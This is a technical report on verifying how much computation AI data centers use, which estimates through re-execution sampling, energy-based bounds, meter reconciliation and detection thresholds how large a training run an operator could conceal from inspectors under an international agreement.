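If 300 checks turn up no failures, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the work is false. With 3,000 checks, the limit falls to about 0.1%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the facility, but the amount of computation that could be hidden does. At the imagined facility, 1% of the declared chip-hours could hold about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 0.1% could hold a tenth of that. These limits assume that every check on a false item exposes it and that the verifier samples in proportion to chip-hours. Otherwise, an operator could put its false entries in a few very large jobs that the verifier would be unlikely to sample.

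The working paper also considers zero-knowledge proofs, which would let an operator prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. The proofs are slow to produce, and one for a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on a single chip. But a facility with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them and complete about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed in a day, a checker could be 95% confident that at most 0.028% of requests were false. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips, if the reported trend continues.

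Rerun segments can match the declared results even when the training history is false. Baker and colleagues discuss operators who join checkpoints from different training runs and present them as a single run. A random sample of segments would probably miss the few joins, so the verifier should also test every segment with a method that needs little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in how much the parameters change.

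Padding is a bigger problem for the chip-hour balance. The operator could submit code full of unnecessary calculations that its own chips never performed. A verifier rerunning the code would perform them, get the right answer and confirm the inflated chip-hour count. Padding the imagined facility's customer service by 50% would account for all 56.7 million hidden chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest having software and AI models search the code for unused calculations, but they consider padding the hardest kind of inflated claim to counter.

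Sampling the declared jobs can't reveal a job that the operator left off the list. Re-execution sets a minimum for how much computation took place, and the verifier needs a separate maximum, from the chip count or from energy. Kimpson and colleagues also use re-execution for the minimum, because a power meter can't confirm that declared work ran. In their analysis, re-execution lowers the maximum hidden computation consistent with a power record from 1.16 to 0.34 times a chip's capacity in the declared format, but only if the verifier also knows the clock speed.

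### Are totals enough?

According to the working paper, two simple figures, a model's total training FLOP and the split between training and inference, will probably not be enough to catch hidden AI development or use. The rules it considers might require developers to keep their models' written reasoning readable, register every model, use only approved models, or refuse help with fraud or weapons. The hardest violation it considers is an operator secretly using an approved model for a prohibited purpose, which changes neither figure. The paper therefore calls for evidence that can identify every individual run of a model.

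Baker and colleagues also consider the split between training and inference too coarse for most of the rules they study. One reason is that developers increasingly use existing models to write training data for new ones, which is technically inference even though its purpose is training.

One reason to count total computation is its link to AI performance. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year for a decade, and that performance rose fairly regularly with it. Governments have already written rules based on total computation. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Scher and Thiergart also use a limit on training computation as one of their main examples,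 partly because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for its risk. They don't claim this is the ideal rule, and they expect that agreements may later have to cover inference too.

Totals also reveal less, since an operator can disclose how many chip-hours it used for training without revealing customers' messages. Checking the figure may still require confidential access to some of the work.

Most of this disagreement is about which rules an agreement should contain. If states agree to cap the computation used for training, the total is what they need to know, and identifying every request would be excessive. Baker and colleagues note that a cap on how many chips a party owns would require no information about how the chips are used. But if the rule concerns what a model may do, states could learn almost nothing about compliance from even a perfect total.

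Totals are still needed alongside detailed evidence. The working paper's network monitors record the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, but an operator might try to run a hidden job that sends little data through them. The design therefore includes "resource accounting", which compares how busy the hardware should have been with the text or training steps it produced. The working paper cites no published method for this.

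## How much computation can a known amount of energy hide?

Because every operation uses energy, a chip's energy use should put an upper limit on its total computation, which re-execution can't do. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how tight this limit is for a single A100 chip and found that it leaves room for a lot of hidden computation. They calculated that a verifier who knows only the energy used and the number format of the declared work could miss computation equal to at most 1.16 times the chip's capacity, the figure mentioned earlier. In experiments, they showed that this gap is at least 0.41 times capacity.

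### From power to operations

The calculation starts from the earlier balance between electricity and computation, written for one chip's power at each moment:

P = εF + P₀

P is the chip's power, F is the number of operations it performs per second, and ε is the energy per operation. P₀ is the overhead, the power the chip draws whether or not it is calculating. Some of this power comes from current leaking through the transistors.

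The standard formula for switching power, mentioned earlier, is a × K × V² × f. K is the capacitance of the chip's circuits, a is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. If the chip completes n operations per cycle, then F = n × f, and dividing power by F gives

ε = a × K × V² / n

The clock frequency cancels out, so running the same operations faster does not in itself make each one use more energy. But chips need a higher voltage to run at a higher frequency, so in practice the clock still affects the energy used per operation.

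A meter measures only the power P, so its readings can't separate the number of operations from the energy each one uses. On the A100, 16-bit multiplications and additions used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, including overhead. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power between 1.6 × 10¹⁸ and 3.3 × 10¹⁸ of them.

### Four factors behind the energy per operation

ε depends on the number format, the data values, where the data is stored and the voltage. To measure how much each matters, Kimpson and colleagues had an A100 multiply pairs of 2,048 × 2,048 matrices. Each multiplication takes 2 × 2,048³ operations, or about 17 billion, whatever numbers the matrices contain. The researchers tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, two storage locations and six kinds of data.

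| Factor | Why it changes the energy | Spread on the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Longer numbers need more circuitry, and the chip completes fewer operations per cycle | 13.5-fold |
| Data values | Circuits use energy when bits change, and some data changes more bits | 1.88-fold |
| Location of data | Fetching from distant memory switches more circuits | 1.04-fold |
| Voltage | Energy per switch rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5-fold (assumed) |

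Each of the three measured spreads comes from varying one factor while holding the other two fixed, and their product is 26.5. The least efficient combination used 19.5 picojoules per operation and the most efficient used 0.786. The ratio between them, 24.8, is close to that product, so the factors act almost independently.

Number format has by far the largest effect, and newer chips support even shorter formats. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) measured about 46 watts for a test program using 8-bit numbers and 17 watts for one using 4-bit numbers. If the 4-bit program ran at least as fast, its energy per operation was lower by a factor of at least 2.7.

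Data values have a well-established effect on power. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that changing only the numbers in the matrices varied an A100's power by up to 67%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that the chip also ran about 4% slower on random numbers than on constant ones. Together, these differences raised the energy per operation by about 74%. The 2026 paper also cites later work by other researchers that found power changes of nearly 40%.

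The 4% effect of data location holds only for programs like this one, which use each number many times after fetching it. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes that Nvidia's H100 uses 0.52 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and 11.68 for every bit it fetches from main memory. Fetching one 16-bit parameter then takes 187 picojoules, about as much as 360 operations. A chip that answers one request at a time uses each parameter for only two operations per token, so the average is about 94 picojoules per operation. If it handles 100 requests together, it uses each fetched parameter for 200 operations, and the average falls to about 1.5. For a verifier who doesn't know how many requests the chips handled at once, the number of operations a given amount of energy could have powered therefore varies much more than in the matrix experiment.

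Voltage is the only factor Kimpson and colleagues could not measure. The computing center did not let them fix the chip's clock, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz. They instead assumed that voltage can vary by 10% either way, which gives a factor of (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5.

*GreenLLM* (2025) measured energy use across a wider range of clock speeds. On an A100 processing prompts for a language model, energy use was lowest at around 950–1,050 megahertz and rose on either side. At very low speeds the work takes longer, so more overhead accumulates, and at high speeds the voltage rises. The matrix experiment covered only speeds near the top of the range, so it may have missed ways to run the same operations with less energy.

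### Spare energy and spare time

Suppose the operator declares C_d operations, and the verifier is satisfied that they ran. If the chip also performed C_h hidden operations, the energy over the period is

E = ε_d × C_d + ε_h × C_h + E₀

Here ε_d and ε_h are the average energy per declared and per hidden operation, and E₀ is the overhead energy. The verifier knows E and C_d, but knows ε_d and E₀ only to within a range. Hidden work always adds energy, so the verifier has grounds to object only if the total is higher than any honest operator could have reached:

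E > ε_max × C_d + E₀(max)

Hidden work that stays below this ceiling raises no alarm. The most room is left when the declared work and the overhead actually used as little energy as their ranges allow. Dividing that spare energy by the lowest possible energy per hidden operation gives the largest amount of hidden work:

C_h = [(ε_max − ε_min) × C_d + ΔE₀] / ε_h(min)

ΔE₀ is the width of the overhead range. To express the result as a fraction, Kimpson and colleagues divide it by the chip's capacity, meaning the operations it could have performed over the period at its peak rate F_max in the declared format. If h is the share of capacity that the declared work used, the energy cap is

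h × (ε_max − ε_min) / ε_h(min) + ΔP₀ / (ε_h(min) × F_max)

ΔP₀ is the overhead range in watts. The cap rises with h because the verifier is unsure how much energy each declared operation uses, and this uncertainty adds up as more work is declared.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Even at peak speed, the declared work occupies at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. The time cap is therefore

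(1 − h) × γ

where γ is the peak rate in the hidden work's format divided by the peak rate in the declared one. An A100 performs 8-bit operations at twice the rate of 16-bit ones, so γ is 2 if the declared work is 16-bit and the hidden work is 8-bit.

The bound β is the smaller of the two caps. (It is unrelated to the β in the nuclear sampling formula.) On this scale, the concealed training run at the imagined facility comes to about 0.13, because it used 9 × 10²⁵ of the 6.8 × 10²⁶ operations the chips could have performed at peak over the quarter.

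### Measuring the bound

Kimpson and colleagues found the overhead range by measuring the A100 in five different idle states, five times each. It drew 62.9 watts when cold and up to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing 5% for error in the chip's energy counter gives a range of 59.8 to 101.0 watts, which is 41.2 watts wide. The chip stays near the top of this range for only seconds, but they kept it because a meter can't show which idle state a chip is in. Using each state's median would have narrowed the measured spread between states from 33.3 to 23.9 watts.

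They then measured how much energy each extra operation adds. They ran a fixed amount of 16-bit work in a ten-second window, added more and more matrix multiplications, and plotted the total energy. It rose in an almost perfectly straight line, by 0.53 picojoules per added 8-bit operation and 0.77 per added 16-bit operation. For the bound, they used the lower 95% confidence limits, 0.51 and 0.76. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given figures 0.26–0.39 picojoules higher and made the bound look tighter than it is, because that method includes overhead energy the chip was using anyway.

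If the declared work is 16-bit and the hidden work is 8-bit, the energy cap is roughly 0.26 + 2.14h and the time cap is 2 × (1 − h).

| Declared share of capacity (h) | Energy cap | Time cap | Bound β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.6 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

The bound peaks at 42% declared use. When the operator declares almost nothing, most of the chip's time is free, but extra energy use is hard to explain. When the declared work fills the chip, the verifier is very unsure how much energy the work should have used, but no time is left for anything else. The bound can exceed 1 because capacity is counted in 16-bit operations and the chip performs 8-bit ones twice as fast. If the hidden work is also 16-bit, the peak drops to 0.66.

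These figures assume that the verifier has confirmed the declared format. Without that check, the range of energy per declared operation would be nearly 25-fold instead of twofold, and the energy record would hardly limit hidden work.

### A demonstrated gap of 0.41

The bound assumes the worst value for every uncertain quantity, and there may be no real run that could reach them all at once. It also uses Nvidia's published peak rates, which the test programs did not achieve. Kimpson and colleagues measured 8-bit work running only 1.25 times as fast as 16-bit work, and the bound would be 0.91 with their measured rates.

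They therefore also tested how much computation they could actually hide, using pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work, but one also did hidden computation. They set the alarm level three standard deviations above the honest run's average energy. Runs with hidden computation at 0.19, 0.29 and 0.41 of capacity stayed below that level when the declared work took 10%, 15% and 21.6%, respectively. The last stayed below it by less than 1% of the honest run's energy. For declared work at 21.6%, the formula gives a bound of 0.72.

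So the true worst case for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16. Even the lower figure is three times the size of the imagined facility's concealed training run, so a verifier with a power meter and a confirmed number format could not rely on catching a run of that relative size.

### What further checks would add

The bound falls if the verifier knows more. Kimpson and colleagues work through a series of additional checks and assumptions, each relying on the ones before it.

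| What the verifier adds | Condition | β |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | The declared work ran, in its declared format | 1.16 |
| Clock speed and data location | Needs methods that are not ready for use | Not calculated |
| Re-execution of the declared work | Clock speed is known, and energy per operation matches between the two sides' hardware to within 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
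| A minimum energy for hidden work | Hidden operations use at least 2.53 picojoules each, as in two tested AI workloads | 0.071 |
| A narrower overhead range | The chip was never cold during the period | 0.059 |

Re-execution helps because the verifier can measure the energy of the declared work on trusted hardware instead of allowing for anything from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules, or 2–5% of the energy per operation, based on measurements of three more A100s, which agreed to within 2–3%. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, as it might be between chips from different manufacturers, the bound would be about 0.54.

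Three cards from one cluster are a small sample. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) used more than 18,800 hours of data from five computing centers and found that the speed of nominally identical GPUs varied by 8% on average and by as much as 22%. The study did not measure energy per operation, but that may also differ between chips whose speeds differ this much.

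More recent work suggests that an error of a few percent is achievable with enough information. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) predicted the energy use of matrix programs on Nvidia's newer B200. When they assumed a fixed energy per operation, their predictions were off by 5.9% on average and 25% at most. A model that also tracked data movement and voltage cut the average error to 0.7%. But it relied on counts of events inside the chip, which an inspector would have to get from the operator's hardware. They also had to calibrate it for the kind of data being processed, and they write that even another B200 needs its own calibration.

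The largest obstacle to re-execution is clock speed. If the operator's chips may have run at a different clock speed from the one at which the verifier measures the declared work, the whole 1.5-fold voltage factor remains uncertain. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the bound then stays at about 1, so re-execution gains almost nothing over checking the number format.

Three methods could establish a chip's clock speed. The chip could report it in a form the operator can't forge, the facility could lock it by policy, or an antenna near the rack could detect it from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. None is ready for use. An inspector who arrives months later would also need a trustworthy record of the clock speed made while the chip was running, since it can't be measured afterwards.

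### How cheap can hidden work be?

The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming that hidden operations use more energy, not from adding a new check. The earlier figure of 0.51 picojoules was measured by multiplying matrices full of zeros, which uses very little energy but produces nothing useful. To get closer to real AI work, Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, converted it to 8-bit numbers and ran it on data from real text. Each added operation used 2.54 picojoules in one configuration and 3.21 in another. If every hidden operation needs at least 2.53 picojoules, the lower confidence limit, the same spare energy is enough for only a fifth as many operations.

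They present this as a case study, not as a minimum for all useful computation. That caution is justified because the layer used more energy per operation than any of the plain 16-bit multiplications in the first experiment, which needed at most 2.19 picojoules including overhead. More efficient code could probably do useful work with less energy per operation. If the true minimum were half as high, the bound would be about 0.14 instead of 0.071. The layer was also running only a forward pass, as it does when a model answers requests. Training adds steps that may use a different amount of energy per operation.

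The last step lowers the bound from 0.071 to 0.059 by narrowing the overhead range. A chip that is busy throughout the period can't be cold, so the lowest idle readings don't apply, and the range shrinks from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from overhead. If the verifier could measure overhead directly through a trusted sensor, the bound would fall to 0.030.

Kimpson and colleagues also consider the assumption that an operator hiding a training run would use 16-bit numbers, which gives the 0.66 mentioned earlier, or 0.23 with re-execution. They argue that 8-bit integers are not viable for training the kind of model such an operator would want.

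The assumption that hidden training needs 16-bit numbers already looks doubtful. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) reports that a model with about a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens with a form of 8-bit integers, was almost as good as one trained with 16-bit numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a 4-bit format, with accuracy comparable to 8-bit training. Both models are much smaller than the largest ones, but a verifier could not safely rely on the assumption.

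Short formats also raise the time cap. Nvidia lists 4-bit arithmetic as four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on its GB200 chip and six times as fast on its GB300, compared with the twofold difference on the A100. If every other A100 figure stayed the same, the worst case would rise from 1.16 to about 1.6 with γ = 4 and about 1.8 with γ = 6. The other figures would change too, however. Each 4-bit operation probably uses less energy, which would raise the bound further.

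### From one chip to a data center

All of these numbers come from one GPU model, one software driver and one cluster. The A100 dates from 2020, and nobody has published the same measurements for the chips that now fill large AI sites. The formula should apply to those chips too, but its inputs have to be measured again for each type.

The energy readings came from the A100's own counter, for which Nvidia gives no accuracy figure. The 5% tolerance comes from the documentation for much older chips. The A100's power readings also have the sampling gaps described earlier. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) reports that repeated runs of the same program on an A100 gave power readings ranging from 80 to 200 watts. Kimpson and colleagues don't know whether the energy counter has the same gaps. In the matrix experiments, they reduced the risk by repeating the same calculation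 for about a second and a half in each measurement, so that the power was steady.

A real verifier would use a meter outside the chip. The calculation assumes that this meter is perfect, so it leaves out the calibration errors discussed earlier. An outside meter would also measure the power used by the rest of the server, which matters more than those errors. In the example facility, chips account for 70% of IT energy, so a 400-watt chip would come with about 171 watts of other equipment. If the verifier knows that load to within 10%, the overhead range widens by 34 watts. This would raise the worst case only slightly, from 1.16 to about 1.26, but the tightest figure would rise from 0.059 to about 0.10.

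The bound depends only on total energy, not on how power varied from moment to moment, unlike the signature matching in Kimpson's later paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the bound to a whole facility and call that an open question. The extension is simple for identical chips that all run declared work in the same format, because spare energy and spare time both add up across the chips, so β stays the same fraction of a larger capacity. But real sites mix chip types and number formats, and their chips share cooling and power equipment. The operator also decides which chips do which work, so the same facility total could result from many divisions of the work, each with its own bound.

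## How large must a concealed training run be to stand out?

Suppose a data center operator trains a model and leaves the run out of its declaration, but does not tamper with any meters. The readings still include the electricity the run used. Whether a verifier notices depends on how large the run is compared with the meters' error and the error in predicting how much electricity the declared work should have used. The prediction error is usually much larger.

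### The energy of a training run

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak rate of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilization it performs 396 trillion, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

10²⁶ / (3.96 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts of the site's electricity, the run uses about 98 gigawatt-hours (GWh). One gigawatt-hour is 1,000 megawatt-hours.

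Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model that xAI released in 2025, shows how to arrive at a figure like 1.4 kilowatts. Epoch AI starts with the H100's maximum of 700 watts and multiplies it by 2.03 for the other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. It then takes three-quarters of the result, because chips in training draw less than their maximum on average, and gets almost 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Using 1.4 slightly favors the verifier, since it assumes that a hidden run would draw more power and so be easier to detect.

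The same estimate puts Grok 4's training at 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That works out to only 62 GWh per 10²⁶ FLOP, well below 98. Most of the difference comes from speed, because the figures also imply that each chip ran at about 57% of its 16-bit peak, which would be unusually good for 16-bit training. Perhaps xAI did some of the work in a shorter number format, or one of the estimates is wrong, since Epoch AI based them largely on vague public statements. Either way, two runs with the same number of operations on the same type of chip can differ in energy by half or more.

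Newer chips need much less. According to Nvidia, a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 of its current Rubin chips, or 2.5 kilowatts for each. A Rubin chip's peak training rate is 4 quadrillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 quadrillion with 8-bit numbers and 35 quadrillion with 4-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, the site would use this much electricity:

| Size of run | H100, 16-bit | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit | Rubin, 4-bit |
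|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.8 GWh | 4.3 GWh | 1.0 GWh | 0.5 GWh |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 98 GWh | 43 GWh | 9.9 GWh | 5.0 GWh |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 980 GWh | 430 GWh | 99 GWh | 50 GWh |

The figures for short formats are probably too low. Engineers usually keep some steps of training in longer formats, so the chips reach a smaller share of the 4-bit peak. At 20% utilization, the 4-bit run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 10 GWh instead of 5.

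Even the H100 figures are small next to a large site's consumption. A site that averages 800 megawatts and uses all its H100s for one job would finish 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 hours, 10²⁶ in 5 days and 10²⁷ in 51 days. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by common estimates. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimates that the largest data center at the end of 2025 could have completed more than 20 such runs in a month. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

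### Added runs and substituted runs

How much of a run's energy appears as an excess depends on what the operator claims the chips were doing instead. All of it is unexplained if the operator claims they were switched off, but less is if it claims they were idle, because idle servers also draw power. Vercellino and colleagues measured servers with four H100s each at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies. The servers were rated at 3,520 watts and drew about 420 watts when idle. In a simulated data center with every server busy on training and fine-tuning, power peaked at 73% of the rating, or about 2,570 watts per server. At that power, training on supposedly idle chips would leave about 84% of the run's energy as an excess, or 82 GWh for the H100 run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

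A training run that replaces declared work is much harder to detect. Suppose the operator reports that the chips spent those 70 million chip-hours answering customers' requests. In the same researchers' simulation of a site that only answers requests, power peaked at 80% of the rating. By these figures, training uses about 62 watts less per chip than answering requests, so the substitution would lower the servers' consumption by about 4 GWh, and a test for excess electricity alone would miss it.

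The sign of that difference isn't certain. The simulated training site ran fairly small jobs, none of which kept the servers near their maximum. Vercellino and colleagues also cite measurements by Patel and colleagues in a commercial cloud, where training peaked within about 3% of the available power while inference left about 21% unused. On those servers, replacing inference with training could raise consumption. A verifier would therefore need to know how the operator's own jobs behave before drawing conclusions from a difference of a few percent.

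An operator can also free up electricity by doing the declared work more efficiently than it admits. In the laboratory's tests, a server answering a steady 25 requests a second drew about 2.8 kilowatts, and its power barely rose at higher rates. In their simulation, the researchers allowed each server up to 100 coding requests a second, which kept responses under ten seconds. So an operator might declare four servers handling 25 requests a second each, put all 100 on one server, and train on the other three. Customers would wait longer, but the operator would still answer every declared request, and the site's total electricity use would look about right.

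An energy total is therefore useful mainly for detecting added runs. The rest of this calculation assumes an added run whose electricity is entirely unexplained, the easiest case for the verifier.

### Adjusting all the readings at once

A site has many meters, and comparing them two at a time wastes information. The nuclear plants described earlier adjust all their readings together until every balance closes, moving the least certain readings the most. Engineers call this data reconciliation. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, set out the standard solution, which here becomes

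adjusted readings = y − M Cᵀ (C M Cᵀ)⁻¹ C y

y is the list of readings. C is a table with one row for each balance, containing 1 for energy that enters, −1 for energy that leaves and 0 for meters that don't take part. M holds the squared standard uncertainties, and also records any errors that two meters share. C y is then the list of gaps in the unadjusted balances.

The simplest case has three meters and one balance. Power Magazine gives an example in which a flow meter reads 1,000 pounds an hour going in, while two others read 680 and 360 coming out. All three are accurate to about 5%, so nobody needs to suspect that 40 pounds an hour appeared from nowhere. An electrical version, for a site that averages 800 megawatts over 90 days, might look like this:

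| Meter | Reading (GWh) | σ (GWh) | Adjustment (GWh) | Adjusted (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 1,728 | 5 | −2.5 | 1,725.5 |
| Panels that feed IT equipment | 1,376 | 14 | +19.5 | 1,395.5 |
| Cooling, losses and other uses | 320 | 10 | +10.0 | 330.0 |

The readings leave a gap of 1,728 − 1,376 − 320 = 32 GWh. With a single balance and independent errors, reconciliation adjusts each meter's reading by a share of the gap proportional to its σ². The panels' share is 14²/(5² + 14² + 10²), or 61%, so their reading moves by 19.5 GWh.

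To judge whether the adjustments are too large, the verifier adds up their squares after dividing each by its meter's σ. The total is called a chi-squared statistic. With one balance it is simply the squared gap divided by the sum of the squared uncertainties:

χ² = 32² / (5² + 14² + 10²) = 3.2

If all the meters are working within their stated accuracy, χ² exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a gap of 32 GWh passes a test with that limit. The 5% limit rises to 5.99 for two independent balances and 7.81 for three. Nuclear Engineering International reports that software for nuclear plants also applies a chi-squared test to each full set of readings.

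If the gap had been 40 GWh, χ² would have been 5.0 and the records would have failed the test, but the verifier couldn't have told which meter was at fault. Tamhane and Mah show that when a single balance connects all the meters, each adjustment divided by its standard uncertainty is the same size, so every meter looks equally suspicious.

Another balance can break the tie. Suppose the site in the example left a run of 10²⁶ FLOP out of its declaration. The verifier has three independent figures for the site's total energy. The grid meter gives 1,728 GWh, with a σ of 5 GWh. The cooling records, after an allowance for outdoor fans, give 1,715 GWh, with a σ of 24 GWh. The verifier predicts that the declared work should have needed 1,630 GWh, with a σ of 17 GWh. Reconciling all three gives 1,720 GWh and a χ² of 30.6, far above the limit of 5.99. The verifier then leaves out each figure in turn.

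| Figure left out | χ² for the other two | Within the limit of 3.84? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling records | 30.6 | No |
| Grid meter | 8.4 | No |
| Declared work | 0.3 | Yes |

Only the declaration conflicts with both of the others, so the verifier should examine it first. This result depends heavily on the σ of 17 GWh, which is about 1% of the predicted energy. If the verifier could predict the energy of the declared work only to within 5%, the three-way χ² would drop to 1.7, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would go undetected.

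Testing all the balances together can also catch errors that separate tests miss. In one of Tamhane and Mah's examples, four flow readings had to satisfy three balances. Each balance passed on its own because the errors in two readings nearly canceled. The combined χ² was 8.5, above the limit of 7.8, and when Tamhane and Mah tested the adjustments one by one, they identified both doubtful readings.

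Even then, statistical tests sometimes can't show which of two readings is wrong, and the verifier has to use other knowledge of the plant. Tamhane and Mah analyze an ammonia plant in which two hydrogen readings had identical test results, so either could have been wrong. Discarding one of them implied impossible negative flows of hydrogen in several pipes, so the other had to be wrong. At a data center, the verifier could rule out an explanation that required a rack to draw more power than its circuit can carry.

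### The minimum detectable run

For a single total, the nuclear inspectors' 3.3σ rule, with its 5% false alarms and 95% detection, translates directly:

minimum detectable energy = 3.3 × σ × average power × length of period

Here σ is a percentage and covers the uncertainty in everything compared, including the prediction for the declared work. This test detects only an excess. The chi-squared test also detects a shortfall, so at the same false-alarm rate it needs a slightly larger run, about 3.6σ.

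An average of 800 megawatts is realistic for the largest sites now running. Epoch AI puts IT power at 824 megawatts for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and at just over 1,000 for the largest site, Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana. Cooling and other overheads add to these figures, but sites typically average 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

A site averaging 800 megawatts uses 7,008 GWh over a year. With a σ of 0.5%, or 35 GWh, the minimum detectable energy is 115 GWh. At 98 GWh per 10²⁶ FLOP, that is enough for a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five or six times the compute used to train GPT-4. Over 90 days, the site uses 1,728 GWh and the minimum detectable energy falls to 28 GWh. The table gives results for other values of σ and for a site averaging 100 megawatts, along with the equivalent FLOP on H100s.

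| σ | 800 MW, one year | 800 MW, 90 days | 100 MW, one year | 100 MW, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 69 GWh (7 × 10²⁵) | 17 GWh (1.7 × 10²⁵) | 8.6 GWh (9 × 10²⁴) | 2.1 GWh (2 × 10²⁴) |
| 0.5% | 115 GWh (1.2 × 10²⁶) | 28 GWh (2.9 × 10²⁵) | 14 GWh (1.5 × 10²⁵) | 3.6 GWh (4 × 10²⁴) |
| 1% | 231 GWh (2.3 × 10²⁶) | 57 GWh (6 × 10²⁵) | 29 GWh (2.9 × 10²⁵) | 7.1 GWh (7 × 10²⁴) |
| 2% | 461 GWh (4.7 × 10²⁶) | 114 GWh (1.2 × 10²⁶) | 58 GWh (6 × 10²⁵) | 14 GWh (1.4 × 10²⁵) |
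| 5% | 1,150 GWh (1.2 × 10²⁷) | 284 GWh (2.9 × 10²⁶) | 144 GWh (1.5 × 10²⁶) | 36 GWh (3.6 × 10²⁵) |

The 0.5% row is optimistic because a good grid meter alone has a σ of about 0.3%, so the prediction for the declared work would have to be accurate to 0.4%. Comparing the grid meter with the panels that feed the racks gives a σ of 1.2%, and heat records have a σ of 1.4%. Water records have a σ of 8.6%, so a concealed run at an 800-megawatt site would have to exceed about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, to stand out in a year's record. If the operator declared the chips idle rather than switched off, every threshold in FLOP rises by about a fifth.

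Smaller sites are easier to check because the same run uses a larger share of their electricity. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s uses 0.14% of a year's electricity at the 800-megawatt site and 1.1% at the 100-megawatt site. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that a large run could be split among groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in different places, and they expect a state evading an agreement to try something like this.

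Such groups are harder to detect at large sites. Five thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts, which is 7% of the consumption of a 100-megawatt site but only 0.9% at an 800-megawatt one. With a σ of 0.5%, the alarm-and-detection threshold is 1.65% of a site's electricity. Two groups of 5,000 H100s at separate 800-megawatt sites could therefore complete 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months without either group's consumption reaching the threshold.

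A verifier could add the two sites' residuals. Independent errors partly cancel, which lowers the threshold for the pair to about 1.2% of their combined electricity, or 19 megawatts, still above the hidden 14 megawatts. With ten such sites, pooling would lower the threshold to about 0.5%, and a hidden 7 megawatts at each would stand out. But if all the sites used the same model of meter with the same calibration error, pooling would not lower the threshold.

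### Choosing the period

Shortening the balance period makes sudden training runs easier to detect, but not slow ones. Over 30 days, the 800-megawatt site's threshold is only 9.5 GWh, low enough to catch a sudden run of 10²⁵ FLOP. But calibration errors don't average out, so with a σ of 0.5%, 1.65% of the site's power can go unnoticed however long the period is. At 800 megawatts that is about 13 megawatts, so an operator could train on about 9,400 H100s month after month without reaching the threshold in any period.

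How much the operator can hide then depends on how long it is willing to train. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of resources, because a developer could start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish sooner. The length of leading runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend would reach nine months around 2027. In nine months, 9,400 H100s can perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

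An international agreement could weaken this limit. Epoch AI's calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving about threefold a year and that the same amount of money buys 1.35 times as much chip performance as it did the year before. If the agreement slowed that progress, an operator would lose less by starting early and training for longer. An operator with no legal way to train at scale might also accept an inefficient run.

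A verifier would therefore do best to balance the records over periods of different lengths. A monthly balance catches a burst of training, while an annual one shows how much a slow run could have accumulated. Fixed calendar quarters can miss a run that spans two of them. A 40 GWh run from mid-February to mid-May puts about 20 GWh in each quarter, below the 28 GWh threshold, but a 90-day balance starting in mid-February includes all of it. Calculating overlapping balances afterward takes almost no extra work, but the verifier has to raise the alarm threshold because more tests create more chances of a false alarm.

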